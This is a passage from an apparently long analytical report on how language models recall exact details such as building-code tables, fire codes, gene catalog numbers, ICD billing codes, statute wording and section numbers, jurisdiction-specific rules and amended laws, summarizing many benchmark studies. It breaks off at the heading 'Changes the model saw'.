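The best support for the claim comes from construction. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AECBench*, tested nine models on 4,800 questions in Chinese about architecture, engineering and construction. Engineers wrote most of the questions, and specialists with more than ten years of experience reviewed them. Several groups of questions share one format, with four options and one right answer, but differ in how specific the knowledge is. Averaging the scores of the nine models gives:

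| What the question requires | Average (%) | Lowest and highest model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The term for a definition | 97.3 | 95.0 to 98.5 |
| A general design concept | 83.6 | 70.9 to 90.3 |
| The code that an excerpt comes from | 73.9 | 63.6 to 87.3 |
| A requirement in the text of a code | 68.6 | 54.1 to 84.0 |
| A requirement in a table of a code | 45.3 | 34.9 to 63.5 |

All nine models did best on design concepts, worse on requirements in the text of a code, and worst on requirements in its tables, but in the Chinese planning examination the order of the subjects varied from model to model. The nine models scored on average 15 points lower on requirements in text, and 38 points lower on requirements in tables, than on design concepts. Many of the numbers planners need, including Portland's setbacks, are in tables.

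One of the table questions requires the maximum axial compression ratio, a limit on how heavily a wall may be loaded, for a wall in an earthquake zone under given conditions. A model can use general principles about why heavily loaded walls fail in earthquakes to rule out an absurd answer, but to choose among the remaining limits it has to recall which one the Chinese code sets for that type of wall.

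A follow-up experiment shows that missing knowledge causes much of the models' difficulty with tables. When the researchers added the relevant table to the prompt, rewritten by experts as ordinary sentences, the average rose from 45.3 to 98.9 percent. The models could evidently understand the questions, although the experts' sentences may have made the answers fairly easy to find. When software instead converted an image of the table into HTML, the format of web pages, the average rose only to 72.7 percent. Some of the remaining errors came from the conversion, which handled merged cells badly, and others presumably came from the models misreading the table.

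The comparison is imperfect because the design questions ask a model to fill in a missing concept, and the surrounding text may give the answer away. Liang and colleagues noticed this in another of their tasks, where a model could often identify a building type from words shared by the question and the right option. Wrong options for a numerical limit can also be harder to dismiss than wrong options for a concept, since 0.5 looks as reasonable as 0.6. Both problems would exaggerate the gap, but they seem unlikely to account for all 38 points.

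The gap also varies by model. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest overall, scored 89.7 percent on design concepts and 84.0 percent on written requirements, a difference of less than 6 points, compared with 20 points for GPT-4o. Better models may therefore close most of the gap for rules in plain text, though R1 still scored only 63.5 percent on the tables. The nine models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones could perform quite differently.

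A model that can recall a rule may still get it wrong in a finished document. Liang and colleagues describe one case in which a model gave the correct seismic grade for a building when they asked for it directly, but repeatedly got it wrong while drafting a complete design proposal. A planner who checks a model with a few direct questions could therefore trust its reports too much.

### Newer models and fire codes

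Fire codes are hard for models because a broad safety duty often depends on a number in another document. In South Korea, an act sets out the general principles and leaves the details to a decree, a rule and finally a technical standard. For *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) built 3,395 multiple-choice questions that each require two linked provisions. To decide whether a floor counts as "windowless", for instance, a model needs the definition in the fire decree and the method of measuring floor area in the building decree.

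Answering from memory, the five models scored between 56 and 67 percent. With both provisions in the prompt, they scored between 79 and 86 percent, so supplying the text removed more than half of the errors. Chae and colleagues did not ask about the purposes of the rules, so their test cannot show whether models recall those better than the rules themselves. Their results fit the finding for Chinese code tables that models often fail on a requirement because they lack its text, and can apply it reasonably well once they have it.

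Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation*, tested more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, both from late 2025. The test had 400 multiple-choice and 100 open questions on Hong Kong's fire safety code. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and local architects and a fire engineer corrected them. Grok-4 scored highest on the multiple-choice questions, with 90 percent, though it may have searched the web. Gemini scored 89 percent and Claude 86 percent.

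These scores may overstate how well newer models have learned the regulations, because many of the questions may not require the local rule. In one, an office wants to route its escape path through a locked storeroom containing paper and solvents. Anyone with a general sense of fire safety would choose the right option, which sends people around the storeroom. When the researchers removed Hong Kong from the prompt, so that it no longer identified whose code applied, average accuracy fell by only 2.5 points, to about 78 percent. If most of the answers depended on figures peculiar to Hong Kong, the drop should have been larger, unless the models inferred the place from the wording. Even a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored above 70 percent without the name.

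The open questions required more than a general principle. One describes a restaurant for 80 people with an exit door that opens inward. The principle that a crowd can jam such a door is enough to reject it, but a full answer also includes the provision that doors serving more than 30 people must open outward. Experts rated the accuracy of five models' open answers between 57 and 66 out of 100, with Claude Opus 4.5 highest. They rated clarity 7 to 14 points higher than accuracy for every model.

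The scoring scheme gave 30 points to an answer with fabricated content and 80 to one that cited a real but irrelevant clause. The ratings are therefore not percentages of correct answers, and a rating of 66 could describe a mixture of excellent and useless answers. The drop from the multiple-choice scores also reflects the change of format, and some experts marked answers down once they realized a machine had written them.

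Experts also have trouble agreeing on what a regulation requires. Qiu and colleagues had to discard 32 of the 100 open questions because raters disagreed too much about the answers, and they note that even Hong Kong's Buildings Department may give different interpretations. Liang and colleagues had to rewrite a question because engineers were unsure whether a university counted as a "school" under the seismic code. Such ambiguity lowers a model's score on regulations regardless of what the model knows, and it probably affects questions about general principles less.

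### Zoning codes

A planner in Portland would want a test of local zoning codes, but none of these benchmarks provides one. Nor does the similarly named *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI agents can read construction drawings and coordinate projects. Results from Chinese building codes may not carry over to an American city. A national seismic code applies to a huge number of buildings, and engineers across the country write about it, but far fewer people have reason to write about the side setback in North Bend.

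In *Freeing the Law with LOCUS*, Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues (2026) collected the codes of 9,239 American cities and counties, after finding that local ordinances were largely absent from the machine-readable collections that researchers use. Developers may still have included these ordinances in training data, since many cities publish their codes online. Researchers could now use the new collection to test models on zoning in thousands of places, by asking for the purpose of a setback and then for the distance, and measuring how much accuracy falls between the two questions.

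## Exact wording, section numbers, codes and doses

Researchers asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, for the abbreviations and catalog numbers of genes. It gave the right abbreviation for nearly every gene but the right catalog number for fewer than one in ten. Medical billing codes, section numbers, quotations and drug doses all resemble catalog numbers to some degree, because each is right only if every character is right.

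### Why a near miss is worthless

An identifier is a label that an organization assigns to something so that people and computers can refer to it without confusion. It is arbitrary when nothing about the thing determines the label. *From memorization to generalization* (Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026) illustrates this with the gene for tumor protein p53. The gene's symbol, TP53, abbreviates the name, so a biologist who had forgotten the symbol could probably work it out. The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee, which names human genes, lists the gene in its catalog as HGNC:11998, a number that cannot be worked out from knowledge of biology.

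A wrong identifier also rarely looks wrong. In the Gene Ontology, a catalog of what genes do, GO:0060219 stands for the development of light-sensing cells in the eye. As Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues note in *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2024), changing one digit gives GO:0060519, the code for a kind of cell adhesion in the growing prostate.

American hospitals and doctors report diagnoses to insurers in codes from ICD-10-CM, the American version of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases. The code for acute kidney failure, a sudden loss of kidney function, is N17.9 when the doctor gives no further detail. The letter N covers diseases of the urinary tract and reproductive organs, 17 stands for acute kidney failure, and 9 means "unspecified". The code is therefore only partly arbitrary, since anyone who knows the system can narrow it down. But nothing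 about the disease makes it 17 instead of 18, and its neighbors are real codes too:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N17.9 | Acute kidney failure, unspecified |
| N17.0 | Acute kidney failure with tubular necrosis |
| N18.9 | Chronic kidney disease, unspecified |
| N71.9 | Inflammatory disease of the uterus, unspecified |

If the correct code is N17.9, for unspecified acute kidney failure, writing N18.9 instead would record a sudden and often reversible illness as a lasting one. Writing N17.0 would report a specific kind of kidney damage that the doctor may never have found. N71.9 only swaps two digits, but it is a code for inflammation of the uterus, so a claims clerk might notice the error if the patient were a man.

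Section numbers work much the same way. The injured cyclist's two-year deadline is in section 12.110(1) of the Oregon Revised Statutes. Section 12.115(1), one digit away, also covers negligent injuries, but it sets an outer limit of ten years from the negligent act, even if the injury is discovered late. Section 12.120(2) allows one year for libel and slander claims. If a model cited 12.115(1), a reader who looked it up would find a real law on the right subject and might well conclude that the cyclist had until 2035 to sue.

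Researchers sometimes give partial credit for a near miss. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) uses a "prefix" score that ignores the last level or two of a diagnosis code, so N17.0 would count as a match for N17.9. The score shows developers how close a model came, but N17.0 would still be the wrong code for a billing office to submit.

### One gene, two labels

The gene study is the cleanest comparison of general and specific recall because it varies only which label it requests. Pericharla and colleagues gave three models the full names of a sample of several hundred human genes, from famous to obscure. They asked for each gene's symbol in one test and its catalog number in the other, and counted only exact matches as correct.

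| Answer requested | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol (% correct) | 79.5 | 95.0 | 98.7 |
| Catalog number (% correct) | 0.0 | 2.0 | 8.5 |

GPT-4o clearly had some knowledge of these genes, so ignorance of the subject can't explain its failure on the catalog numbers. But the average gene symbol appeared about 9,300 times in a large archive of biomedical papers, and the average catalog number about once. The table therefore can't show how much of the failure was due to the numbers being arbitrary and how much to their being rare.

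In a second experiment, Pericharla and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model on 600 pairs from each of several catalogs and tested it on those pairs and 600 others. For the Gene Ontology, it newly learned 43 percent of the pairs it had studied but only 1 percent of the others. For gene symbols, it newly got 8 percent of the unstudied pairs right but lost 4 percent that it had known before. Studying some gene symbols evidently helped the model a little with others, but studying the Gene Ontology's arbitrary numbers gave almost no such help.

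The models also did worse when the researchers supplied the catalog number and asked for the gene. GPT-4o named 0.3 percent of the genes. So a user who checks a code by asking the same model what it means may be relying on even weaker recall.

### Billing codes since GPT-4

The best-known test of how well models recall medical codes is now dated. In *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024) collected more than 27,000 diagnosis and procedure codes from the records of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. They gave each of four models the description of a code and asked for the code, with nothing to consult. GPT-4 did best, giving exactly the right answer for 45.9 percent of codes in the older diagnosis system, ICD-9-CM, 33.9 percent in ICD-10-CM, and 49.8 percent in CPT, the five-digit codes for medical procedures.

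GPT-4 did far better on the general part of a code than on the whole code. In ICD-10-CM, the first three characters give the type of disease and the rest give the details. The researchers found errors were most likely after the third character, and 86.5 percent of GPT-4's wrong answers had at least three consecutive characters right. If those characters began at the start of the code, GPT-4 found the right type of disease for about nine descriptions in ten and the right full code for one in three.

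The wrong codes often had meanings close to the correct ones. Mount Sinai's *Despite AI Advancements, Human Oversight Remains Essential* (2024), a press release on the study, mentions that GPT-4 answered "nodular prostate without urinary obstruction" with the code for "nodular prostate". Other errors made no sense, such as the procedure code that nearly every model repeated most often, 84120, which is a urine test for porphyrins. The researchers could find no pattern behind the repeated codes.

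GPT-4 also did much better on common codes. It got 75.5 percent right on a sample of 200 ICD-10-CM codes weighted toward them. The typical code in that sample appeared about 1,700 times a year in the hospital records, compared with nine times for the typical code in the full list. *AI integration in nephrology* (2024) reports that ChatGPT 4.0 reached 99 percent accuracy on ICD-10 codes for kidney disease, which seems to contradict the study. Code frequency may explain the difference, since the usual diagnoses in this single specialty are probably common ones.

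*Can Large Language Models abstract Medical Coded Language?* (Lee and Lindsey, 2024) tested language models on the broadest and narrowest levels of the ICD coding system. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 matched every ICD chapter, such as infectious diseases, to its range of codes. The researchers then mixed fake codes with real ones, often by changing the last character, and told the models to name only the real ones. GPT-4 skipped 36 percent of the fakes, and the other seven models named every one. Judging by the reported fractions, the test appears to have had only 11 fake codes. The paper's sample query also treats A12.01 as real, although ICD-10 has no category A12, so the exact scores deserve little weight.

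A 2026 experiment comes close to repeating the Mount Sinai test. Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, work at Amazon and mainly study how software can ask doctors about gaps in their notes. As a side check, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the official descriptions of one to five codes at a time and asked for the codes. They report a score called F1:

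F1 = 2c / (g + n)

Here c is the number of correct codes, g the number the model gives and n the number it should have given. If the model gives one code for each description, g equals n and F1 is simply c / n, the share of codes it got exactly right. The results are therefore roughly comparable with GPT-4's:

| ICD-10-CM codes, from their descriptions | GPT-4, late 2023 (% exact) | Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 (F1) |
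|---|---|---|
| Drawn from the whole system | not tested | 43.8 |
| Drawn from a list of codes in hospital records | 33.9 | 81.1 |
| Weighted by how often hospitals use them | 75.5 | 87.1 |

For codes in everyday use, the error rate has fallen by about half, from roughly 25 percent to 13. The second row shows a larger improvement, but part of it may come from differences between the two lists, which are from different hospitals. The Mount Sinai list included many very rare codes. In the first row, which covers the whole system of about 70,000 codes, Opus 4.6 still missed more than half, even when given the official description.

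Some of those misses may be errors in the answer key. M54.5 stopped being valid for billing in October 2021, when three more specific codes for low back pain, including M54.50, replaced it. Cohen and colleagues' key has M54.5, and they give M54.50 as an example of a "close-but-wrong" code. Anthropic has also released stronger models since Opus 4.6.

Choosing codes from a patient's record is harder, because the model must also work out the diagnosis. In *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Medical Coding* (2025), OpenAI's o3, which reasons step by step before answering, found the right main ICD-9 code for 136 of 300 patients, compared with 122 for ChatGPT-4. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) reports only 3 successes in a very small test of 25 attempts, along with invented strings that look like codes, such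 as Z99.999W. Neither result shows whether errors came from failing to recall a code or from getting the diagnosis wrong.

Models can learn the list of medical codes if they are trained on it. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* (2025) describes training on 74,260 pairs of codes and descriptions, which raised exact matches from under 1 percent to 97 percent. After further training, the match rate on real clinical notes was 69 percent for the exact code and 87 percent for its category. The low scores of ordinary models thus seem to reflect their training data more than any fixed limit. A hospital that trained its own model would still have to retrain it when the codes changed.

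### Reciting a statute

Lawyers need exact wording as well as exact numbers. If a statute uses "may", an agency can choose whether to grant a permit, while "shall" usually requires the agency to grant it. Blurring that difference can be acceptable when summarizing the statute in conversation, but not when quoting it in a brief.

*LawBench* (Fei, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested 51 models on Chinese law. In one task, models had to recite an article of law given its number. In another, they answered four-option multiple-choice questions about basic legal knowledge. GPT-4 answered 55.2 percent of the knowledge questions correctly but scored 15.4 out of 100 on recitation, where no model scored above 30.

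Those two numbers are on different scales. Guessing alone would earn about 25 percent on the knowledge questions, while the recitation score, ROUGE-L, measures overlapping words. A program finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. If that series has L words, the model's text has m and the true text has r, then

Precision = L / m, Recall = L / r

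and the score is 100 times the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × Precision × Recall / (Precision + Recall).

Scoring an answer by the percentage of words it matches can rank a wrong answer above a right one when one word decides the case. Under Oregon law, an action for injury "shall be commenced within two years". A model that recited "shall be commenced within ten years" would match five of the six words and score 83. If it wrote "she has two years to sue", it would match only "two years" and score 33, although the answer is right.

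GPT-4's score of 15.4 therefore means that it could not recite the articles, but does not measure how often it misstated the law, since a paraphrase and an invented article could both score 15. If statutes resemble genes in this respect, the task was also harder because the model had to go from the article's number to its content. Of the six models that Fei and colleagues report in detail, Fuzi-Mingcha, a small model with extra training on Chinese judicial texts, had the highest recitation score, at 25.2.

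GPT-4 is several generations old, so its recitation score is weak evidence of how current models perform. The closest recent benchmark is AA-Omniscience, but its law questions require only short answers such as section numbers, and a model that can supply the number may still misquote the text.

### Doses

A drug dose is less arbitrary than a code or section number because pharmacology limits its plausible range. A clinician can therefore spot a dose that is a thousand times too large, but may miss a smaller error. For example, patients with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking the same dose every day can kill them. An answer that replaced "weekly" with "daily" would still have the right drug, disease and number of milligrams, and it could look plausible because many other drugs for long-term illness are taken daily.

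The coding and gene studies did not test models on doses, so they don't show how often models get doses wrong. Models may well recall common doses better than rare codes, because labels, leaflets and textbooks repeat those doses in words next to the drug's name. They may be less reliable on adjustments for age, weight and kidney function, because prescribing references often put these in tables, and models did worst on numbers from tables in the Chinese building-code results.

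A model's memory of its training data may not help at all with an individual patient's details. In an audit of 3,000 primary-care visits, Cohen and colleagues looked for facts missing from notes that a model had drafted from recordings. Another model sorted the causes into categories curated by clinical experts, and attributed about a third of the gaps to facts that were only in the patient's chart, such as doses and medical history. If a doctor says "same as last time", a model with only the recording can leave the dose blank or guess. A misheard drug name can do more damage than a missing dose. One error the researchers simulated changed losartan, a blood pressure drug, to lorazepam, a sedative.

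### The objection that professionals look it up

Few competent professionals rely on memory for exact wording, section numbers, codes or doses. Medical coders use searchable indexes, lawyers open the statute, and pharmacists check a reference. A test that forbids lookup may therefore seem unfair. Pericharla and colleagues recommend lookup methods over a model's memory for real work.

Looking codes up makes a large difference. In *Structured Prompt Interrogation and Recursive Extraction of Semantics (SPIRES)* (2024), GPT-3.5 gave 3 of 100 Gene Ontology numbers correctly from memory and 98 with a lookup step. Opus 4.6's score on the full list of diagnosis codes rose from 44 to 70 when a program looked up the codes. Low recall scores matter little for an office that always uses a lookup.

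But a chatbot can supply an identifier that nobody requested. If a user asks how long the cyclist has to sue, the chatbot may give a section number along with the deadline. The number makes the whole answer look as if someone had checked it, and the user has to realize that it still needs checking.

Software that checks only whether a code exists and is billable would have missed most of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM codes in the Mount Sinai study. Of these, 18.5 percent did not exist and 12.7 percent were real headings but too general for billing. The other 69 percent were valid, billable codes for something else. To catch those, the coder has to read each code's official description and compare it with the diagnosis.

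That comparison is usually quick. Finding N18.9 in the index and seeing the word "chronic" takes perhaps a minute, while checking a model's explanation of why a kidney failed could take an expert much longer. A wrong identifier may therefore do less harm than a wrong principle in an office that checks every code. The cyclist's section number needs more care because section 12.115(1) also concerns negligent injuries, and a reader has to continue to section 12.110(1) to learn that a shorter deadline applies.

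## Which place's rule applies, and which year's version

A model can quote a provision word for word, with the right section number, and still give the wrong rule. The provision may apply in a jurisdiction other than the user's (a place error), or the quoted wording may not have been in force on the relevant date (a version error).

A model can apply the wrong place's rule when asked about unemployment insurance in the United States. A federal statute, 26 U.S.C. § 3306, makes a business an employer if it has someone at work "on each of some 20 days during the calendar year", each in a different week, or if it pays $1,500 in wages in a quarter. States can set their own test, and Alaska's covers anyone who employs a worker at any time, according to an official comparison reproduced in *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025). Suppose a café owner in Anchorage hires one helper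 for two weeks and pays him $900. She is an employer under Alaska's test but not the federal one, so a model that quoted the federal text perfectly would mislead her about her duties to the state.

German tenancy law provides an example of a version error. A tenant can object to a landlord's notice if moving out would cause hardship. Until the end of 2024, section 574b of the German Civil Code required the objection in writing, which in German law means with a handwritten signature. Since January 1, 2025, it has required only "text form", so an email is enough. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) turns this change into a test question, in which a tenant emails his objection on February 20, 2025, and the landlord rejects it for lack of a signature. The objection is valid, but an answer based on the 2024 wording would call it invalid, and the tenant might give up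 his home.

### American court cases and the models of 2023

The best-known evidence on place is now dated. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models from 2023 about American federal court cases, without giving the models anything to consult. They drew 5,000 cases from each level of the courts: the Supreme Court, the regional courts of appeals and the district courts, where trials take place.

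The 14 tasks ran from easy to hard. The easy ones were to say whether a case existed, which court decided it, what its citation was and who wrote the opinion. Others required some knowledge of the text. These were to say whether the court affirmed or reversed the decision below, quote the opinion, name an earlier case it cites, and give the year the court overruled the case. The hardest were to say whether two cases agreed, and to state a case's facts, procedural history, later history, legal question and holding.

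Dahl and colleagues checked the models' answers to nine of the tasks against existing records. For the other five, they asked each question twice, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and counted a hallucination only if the two answers contradicted each other. This gives a lower bound on the hallucination rate, since a model can repeat the same falsehood. Even so, the models contradicted themselves on a case's central holding at least 63 percent of the time.

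On the tasks with an answer key, GPT-4 hallucinated 58 percent of the time, GPT-3.5 69 percent, Google's PaLM 2 72 percent and Meta's Llama 2 88 percent. Abstentions counted as acceptable but were few, so these figures are close to the share of answers that were wrong.

On average, the models did best on the Supreme Court and worst on the district courts. Some of that difference comes from the questions, because the citation in the prompt shows which series of law reports published the case. That leaves one possible court for a Supreme Court case, 13 for an appeal and 94 for a district case. GPT-4 named the wrong court for none of the Supreme Court cases, 49 percent of the appeals and 83 percent of the district cases. The order reversed when the task was to supply the citation and the prompt included a few sample answers. GPT-4 then got 69 percent of the Supreme Court citations wrong and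 27 percent of the district ones.

Region mattered less, with average error rates for the courts of appeals running from roughly 68 to 76 percent. Rates were lowest for the court that covers California and its neighbors and for three courts in the Northeast, and highest for the District of Columbia's court, which lawyers consider one of the most influential. Among Supreme Court cases, prominence in the citation network reduced errors only above about the 90th percentile, where they dropped sharply. The models did better on cases from the 1950s and 1960s than on the oldest or newest cases.

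Dahl and colleagues also asked about dissents by judges who had not dissented, and about when the Supreme Court overruled cases that it has never overruled. PaLM 2 answered as if these false premises were true 99 percent of the time, GPT-4 69 percent and GPT-3.5 52 percent. Llama 2 did so only 2 percent of the time, but largely because it answered that real cases or justices did not exist. All four models' confidence in their answers was also higher than their accuracy justified.

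Current models recall far more than earlier ones, but AA-Omniscience has no published error rates for law, or for individual courts or regions, so it cannot show whether recall has become more even as errors have fallen.

### The same problems in three cities

People are more likely to ask a chatbot how long a landlord can keep a deposit than who wrote a judicial opinion. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 such everyday problems from a Reddit forum for legal advice, removed every sign of where they came from, and set each one in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They asked 2024 versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to answer, cite a provision and summarize it. Two lawyers then looked up each provision and compared it with the summary.

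The lawyers found some hallucination in 45 percent of the answers for Los Angeles, 55 percent for London and 61 percent for Sydney. These figures include small slips, such as a reference to the neighboring subsection. Serious errors rose more steeply, from 24 to 37 to 46 percent. The gap between the cities also depended heavily on the area of law:

| Answers with a hallucination (%) | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
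|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 43 | 48 | 41 |
| Family | 43 | 55 | 56 |
| Crime and traffic | 41 | 55 | 68 |
| Housing | 55 | 61 | 79 |

Answers about employment were no worse for Sydney than for Los Angeles. A national statute, the Fair Work Act, governs most employment in Australia, and 39 percent of the answers that cited it contained an error. Housing falls under state law, and all 32 answers that cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales were wrong. Curran and colleagues suggest that models have seen more text about laws that cover more people. California has about 39 million people and New South Wales about 8 million.

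Size is only one possible explanation. Housing had the most errors in all three cities, so the subject itself is hard. California also gathers its law into a few large codes, which writers cite constantly and which may be easier to learn than dozens of separate acts. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles but 78 for London.

Only 0.5 percent of the answers cited a law that did not exist. The models usually named a real act but got the section or its contents wrong. One answer for Sydney cited a section about challenges to parole decisions as the source of a court's power to order the arrest of a defendant who fails to appear. Because the lawyers compared each summary with the provision it cited, the test mainly measures how badly models misstate local law, and is a weaker measure of how often they apply another country's law. When a model gave the same answer in most of ten attempts,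 that answer was less likely to contain an error.

Models may do even worse on the law of smaller legal systems. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) ranked 33 models on questions from decided Thai cases. Only five of the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, recalled any Thai law without a search tool.

### When the question names no place

A model can apply local law only if it has some sign of where the user is. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) asked seven models about 60 topics, such as unemployment insurance coverage, in English and Chinese without naming a country. When told to give a single direct answer, the models relied on American rules in 74.5 percent of their answers to English prompts and on China's rules in 53.3 percent of their answers to Chinese prompts.

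The direction was the same for all seven models, four American and three Chinese. In the Chinese planning examination, by contrast, a model's main training language made a large difference to its score. A model does not necessarily assume the country whose rules it knows best, so a Chinese model that knows Chinese law well may still answer an English question with American law. Immigrants and foreign students are the most exposed to this error, since they often ask in a different language from the one used in the rules they must follow.

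The 74.5 percent figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. The prompts were bare phrases, shorter than most real questions, and when a prompt did not demand one answer, the models often compared several countries or kept to general principles. Still, the error does reach real clients. Wang and Suresh cite a report from the 2026 tax season in which Canadian accountants had to correct AI guidance that applied American tax rules to Canadian taxpayers. A user can prevent much of this by naming the city, state and country in the question, though the results from Sydney show that this does not guarantee a correct rule.

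### Fifty state codes

Lawyers at the U.S. Department of Labor spend about six months on each edition of a comparison of the states' unemployment insurance laws. Hariri and Ho turned the 2023 edition into LaborBench, a set of 3,700 questions, and tested models on a yes-or-no portion with additional questions, including whether Alaska defines "employer" differently from federal law. Answering from memory, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 averaged 54 percent accuracy, barely above the 50 percent expected from random guessing. When the researchers supplied sections retrieved from the state codes, five models averaged 66 percent.

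The results varied greatly by state. Hariri and Ho report them as F1 scores, which fall when a model overlooks an existing law or reports one that doesn't exist. Scores from memory ranged from 0.32 for Louisiana to 0.59 for Mississippi, and scores with retrieval ranged from 0.52 for Virginia to 0.81 for Arkansas. California's score rose by only 0.05 with retrieval, while Idaho's rose by 0.30.

States with larger populations tended to gain less from retrieval (a correlation of −0.40). That would make sense if models already remembered the laws of populous states better, but a small gain can also mean that retrieval worked badly for a long and complicated code. Mississippi, which had the best score from memory, has only about three million people. None of 2,970 other state characteristics predicted the gain once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons.

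The answer key also had errors. In a follow-up study, *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested STARA, a research tool designed around the structure of statutes, and it scored 83 percent. When they read the laws behind its apparent mistakes, they found that the government's lawyers had missed many provisions, including programs or laws in five states that let people keep receiving benefits while starting a business. Correcting the key raised STARA's score to 92 percent. The researchers focused the corrections on STARA's answers, so the true scores of the earlier models remain uncertain.

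One of the questions was whether a state can recover overpaid food stamps from a person's unemployment benefits. Alabama law allows this, and Alaska law does not. STARA answered correctly for both states, while one commercial research product answered yes for both and cited unrelated sections of Alaska's code.

### Guidelines across borders

Medical guidelines can differ between countries even though doctors everywhere draw on much the same research. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives osteoporosis as an example. Guidelines in the United States and in German-speaking countries both aim to find patients at high risk of a fracture. The American guideline combines bone density with a risk calculator called FRAX, which uses about ten variables, while the German-language one uses a tool with about fifty variables in addition to bone density, age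 and gender. An answer that followed the American guideline could therefore be medically sound but differ from what a clinic in Vienna expects.

The most direct comparison is a Google study, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), which used the American and international editions of BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the paired editions for real differences, such as a different first-choice drug or dose limit, and wrote 731 patient scenarios around them. It also graded the answers for adherence to each edition's advice. Adherence was 11.1 points higher for the American edition. Web search narrowed the gap, raising adherence to the international advice by 4.2 points, but supplying the guidance itself worked much better.

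Because Gemini models wrote the scenarios, answered them and graded the answers, errors common to the family could affect the result. The international edition combines American, British, European and other sources, so the 11.1 points measure a lean toward American practice, not failure on any one country's guideline.

The size of the issuing body seems to matter in medicine too. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) tested whether models could give the titles of real guidelines. No model reached 60 percent for any country or international organization. Most models did relatively well on guidelines from the World Health Organization, but four, including GPT-4o, scored zero on those from ESNM, a small international society. GPT-5 did better than DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen models on most guidelines, but not on those from mainland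 China.

### Why an old rule outlasts its repeal

Developers stop collecting a model's training text at a date called the training cutoff, and usually release the model months later. The model's parameters cannot contain anything a legislature enacts after the cutoff. For instance, a model with a July 2026 cutoff will describe Portland's zoning code without the August 2026 RICAP 11 amendments, even to someone who asks the following spring.

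A change made before the cutoff can also fail to replace the old rule, because old text outnumbers new. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 web pages a year mention a filing deadline, that the deadline stood for ten years, and that the legislature changed it one year before the cutoff. The training text would then include 2,000 pages with the old deadline and 200 with the new one:

Share of pages with the new deadline = 200 / (2,000 + 200) ≈ 9%

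At that rate, the new deadline would have to stand for ten years before as much had been written about it as about the old one. Hardly anyone corrects old blog posts. A major reform can shorten that time by prompting a burst of articles, but a small change to a side setback probably won't.

Some evidence for this imbalance comes from real training data. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, searched Dolma, the openly published text collection used to train the model OLMo 2, for the titles of medical reviews. The titles of older reviews, which later authors had had more time to mention, tended to appear more often.

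Legislatures publish many amendments as instructions, such as an order to replace one phrase with another, without stating the resulting rule. Models struggle to merge an amendment into the old statute even when they have both documents. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a test in which models produced exactly the right merged text for 50 percent of single amendments and 21 percent of chains of amendments.

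### Changes the model never saw

Prior and colleagues tested how models handle legal changes made after their cutoff. They wrote 115 questions about German provisions amended after November 1, 2024, and put them to two models with earlier cutoffs, ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Another model graded the answers, and its grades agreed well with those of a legal expert who scored a sample. The table shows the percentage of answers that received full marks for the outcome and for using the right version of the law.

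| Source of the answer | ChatGPT-5.1: outcome | ChatGPT-5.1: version | Claude Sonnet 3.7: outcome | Claude Sonnet 3.7: version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 40 | 14 | 24 | 5 |
| Web search | 47 | 17 | 63 | 56 |
| Statutes filtered by date | 83 | 75 | 87 | 70 |

The 40 percent figure overstates how well ChatGPT-5.1 did. Many of the questions had only two possible outcomes, so guessing would get about half of those right, and none of its answers from memory received full marks for reasoning. Both models had instructions to say when they had too little information. Claude did so 22 times and ChatGPT-5.1 never did. In most cases, the models confidently stated the repealed rule.

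Newer models have later cutoffs and would know these particular amendments, but the same problem returns with the next one.

Recent changes in medical guidance seem to cause fewer errors. Bergamaschi and colleagues compared the December 2025 and September 2026 American editions of BMJ Best Practice and wrote 630 scenarios based on the revisions. Without web search, 70.9 percent of the answers followed the new guidance, though the wrong answers often gave superseded advice. Search added 4.6 points. A guideline committee often confirms what researchers have already published and many doctors already do, so a model's training data can include the reasons for a change even if it predates the change itself. A legislature's new deadline appears beforehand only in drafts and debates.

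### Changes the model saw

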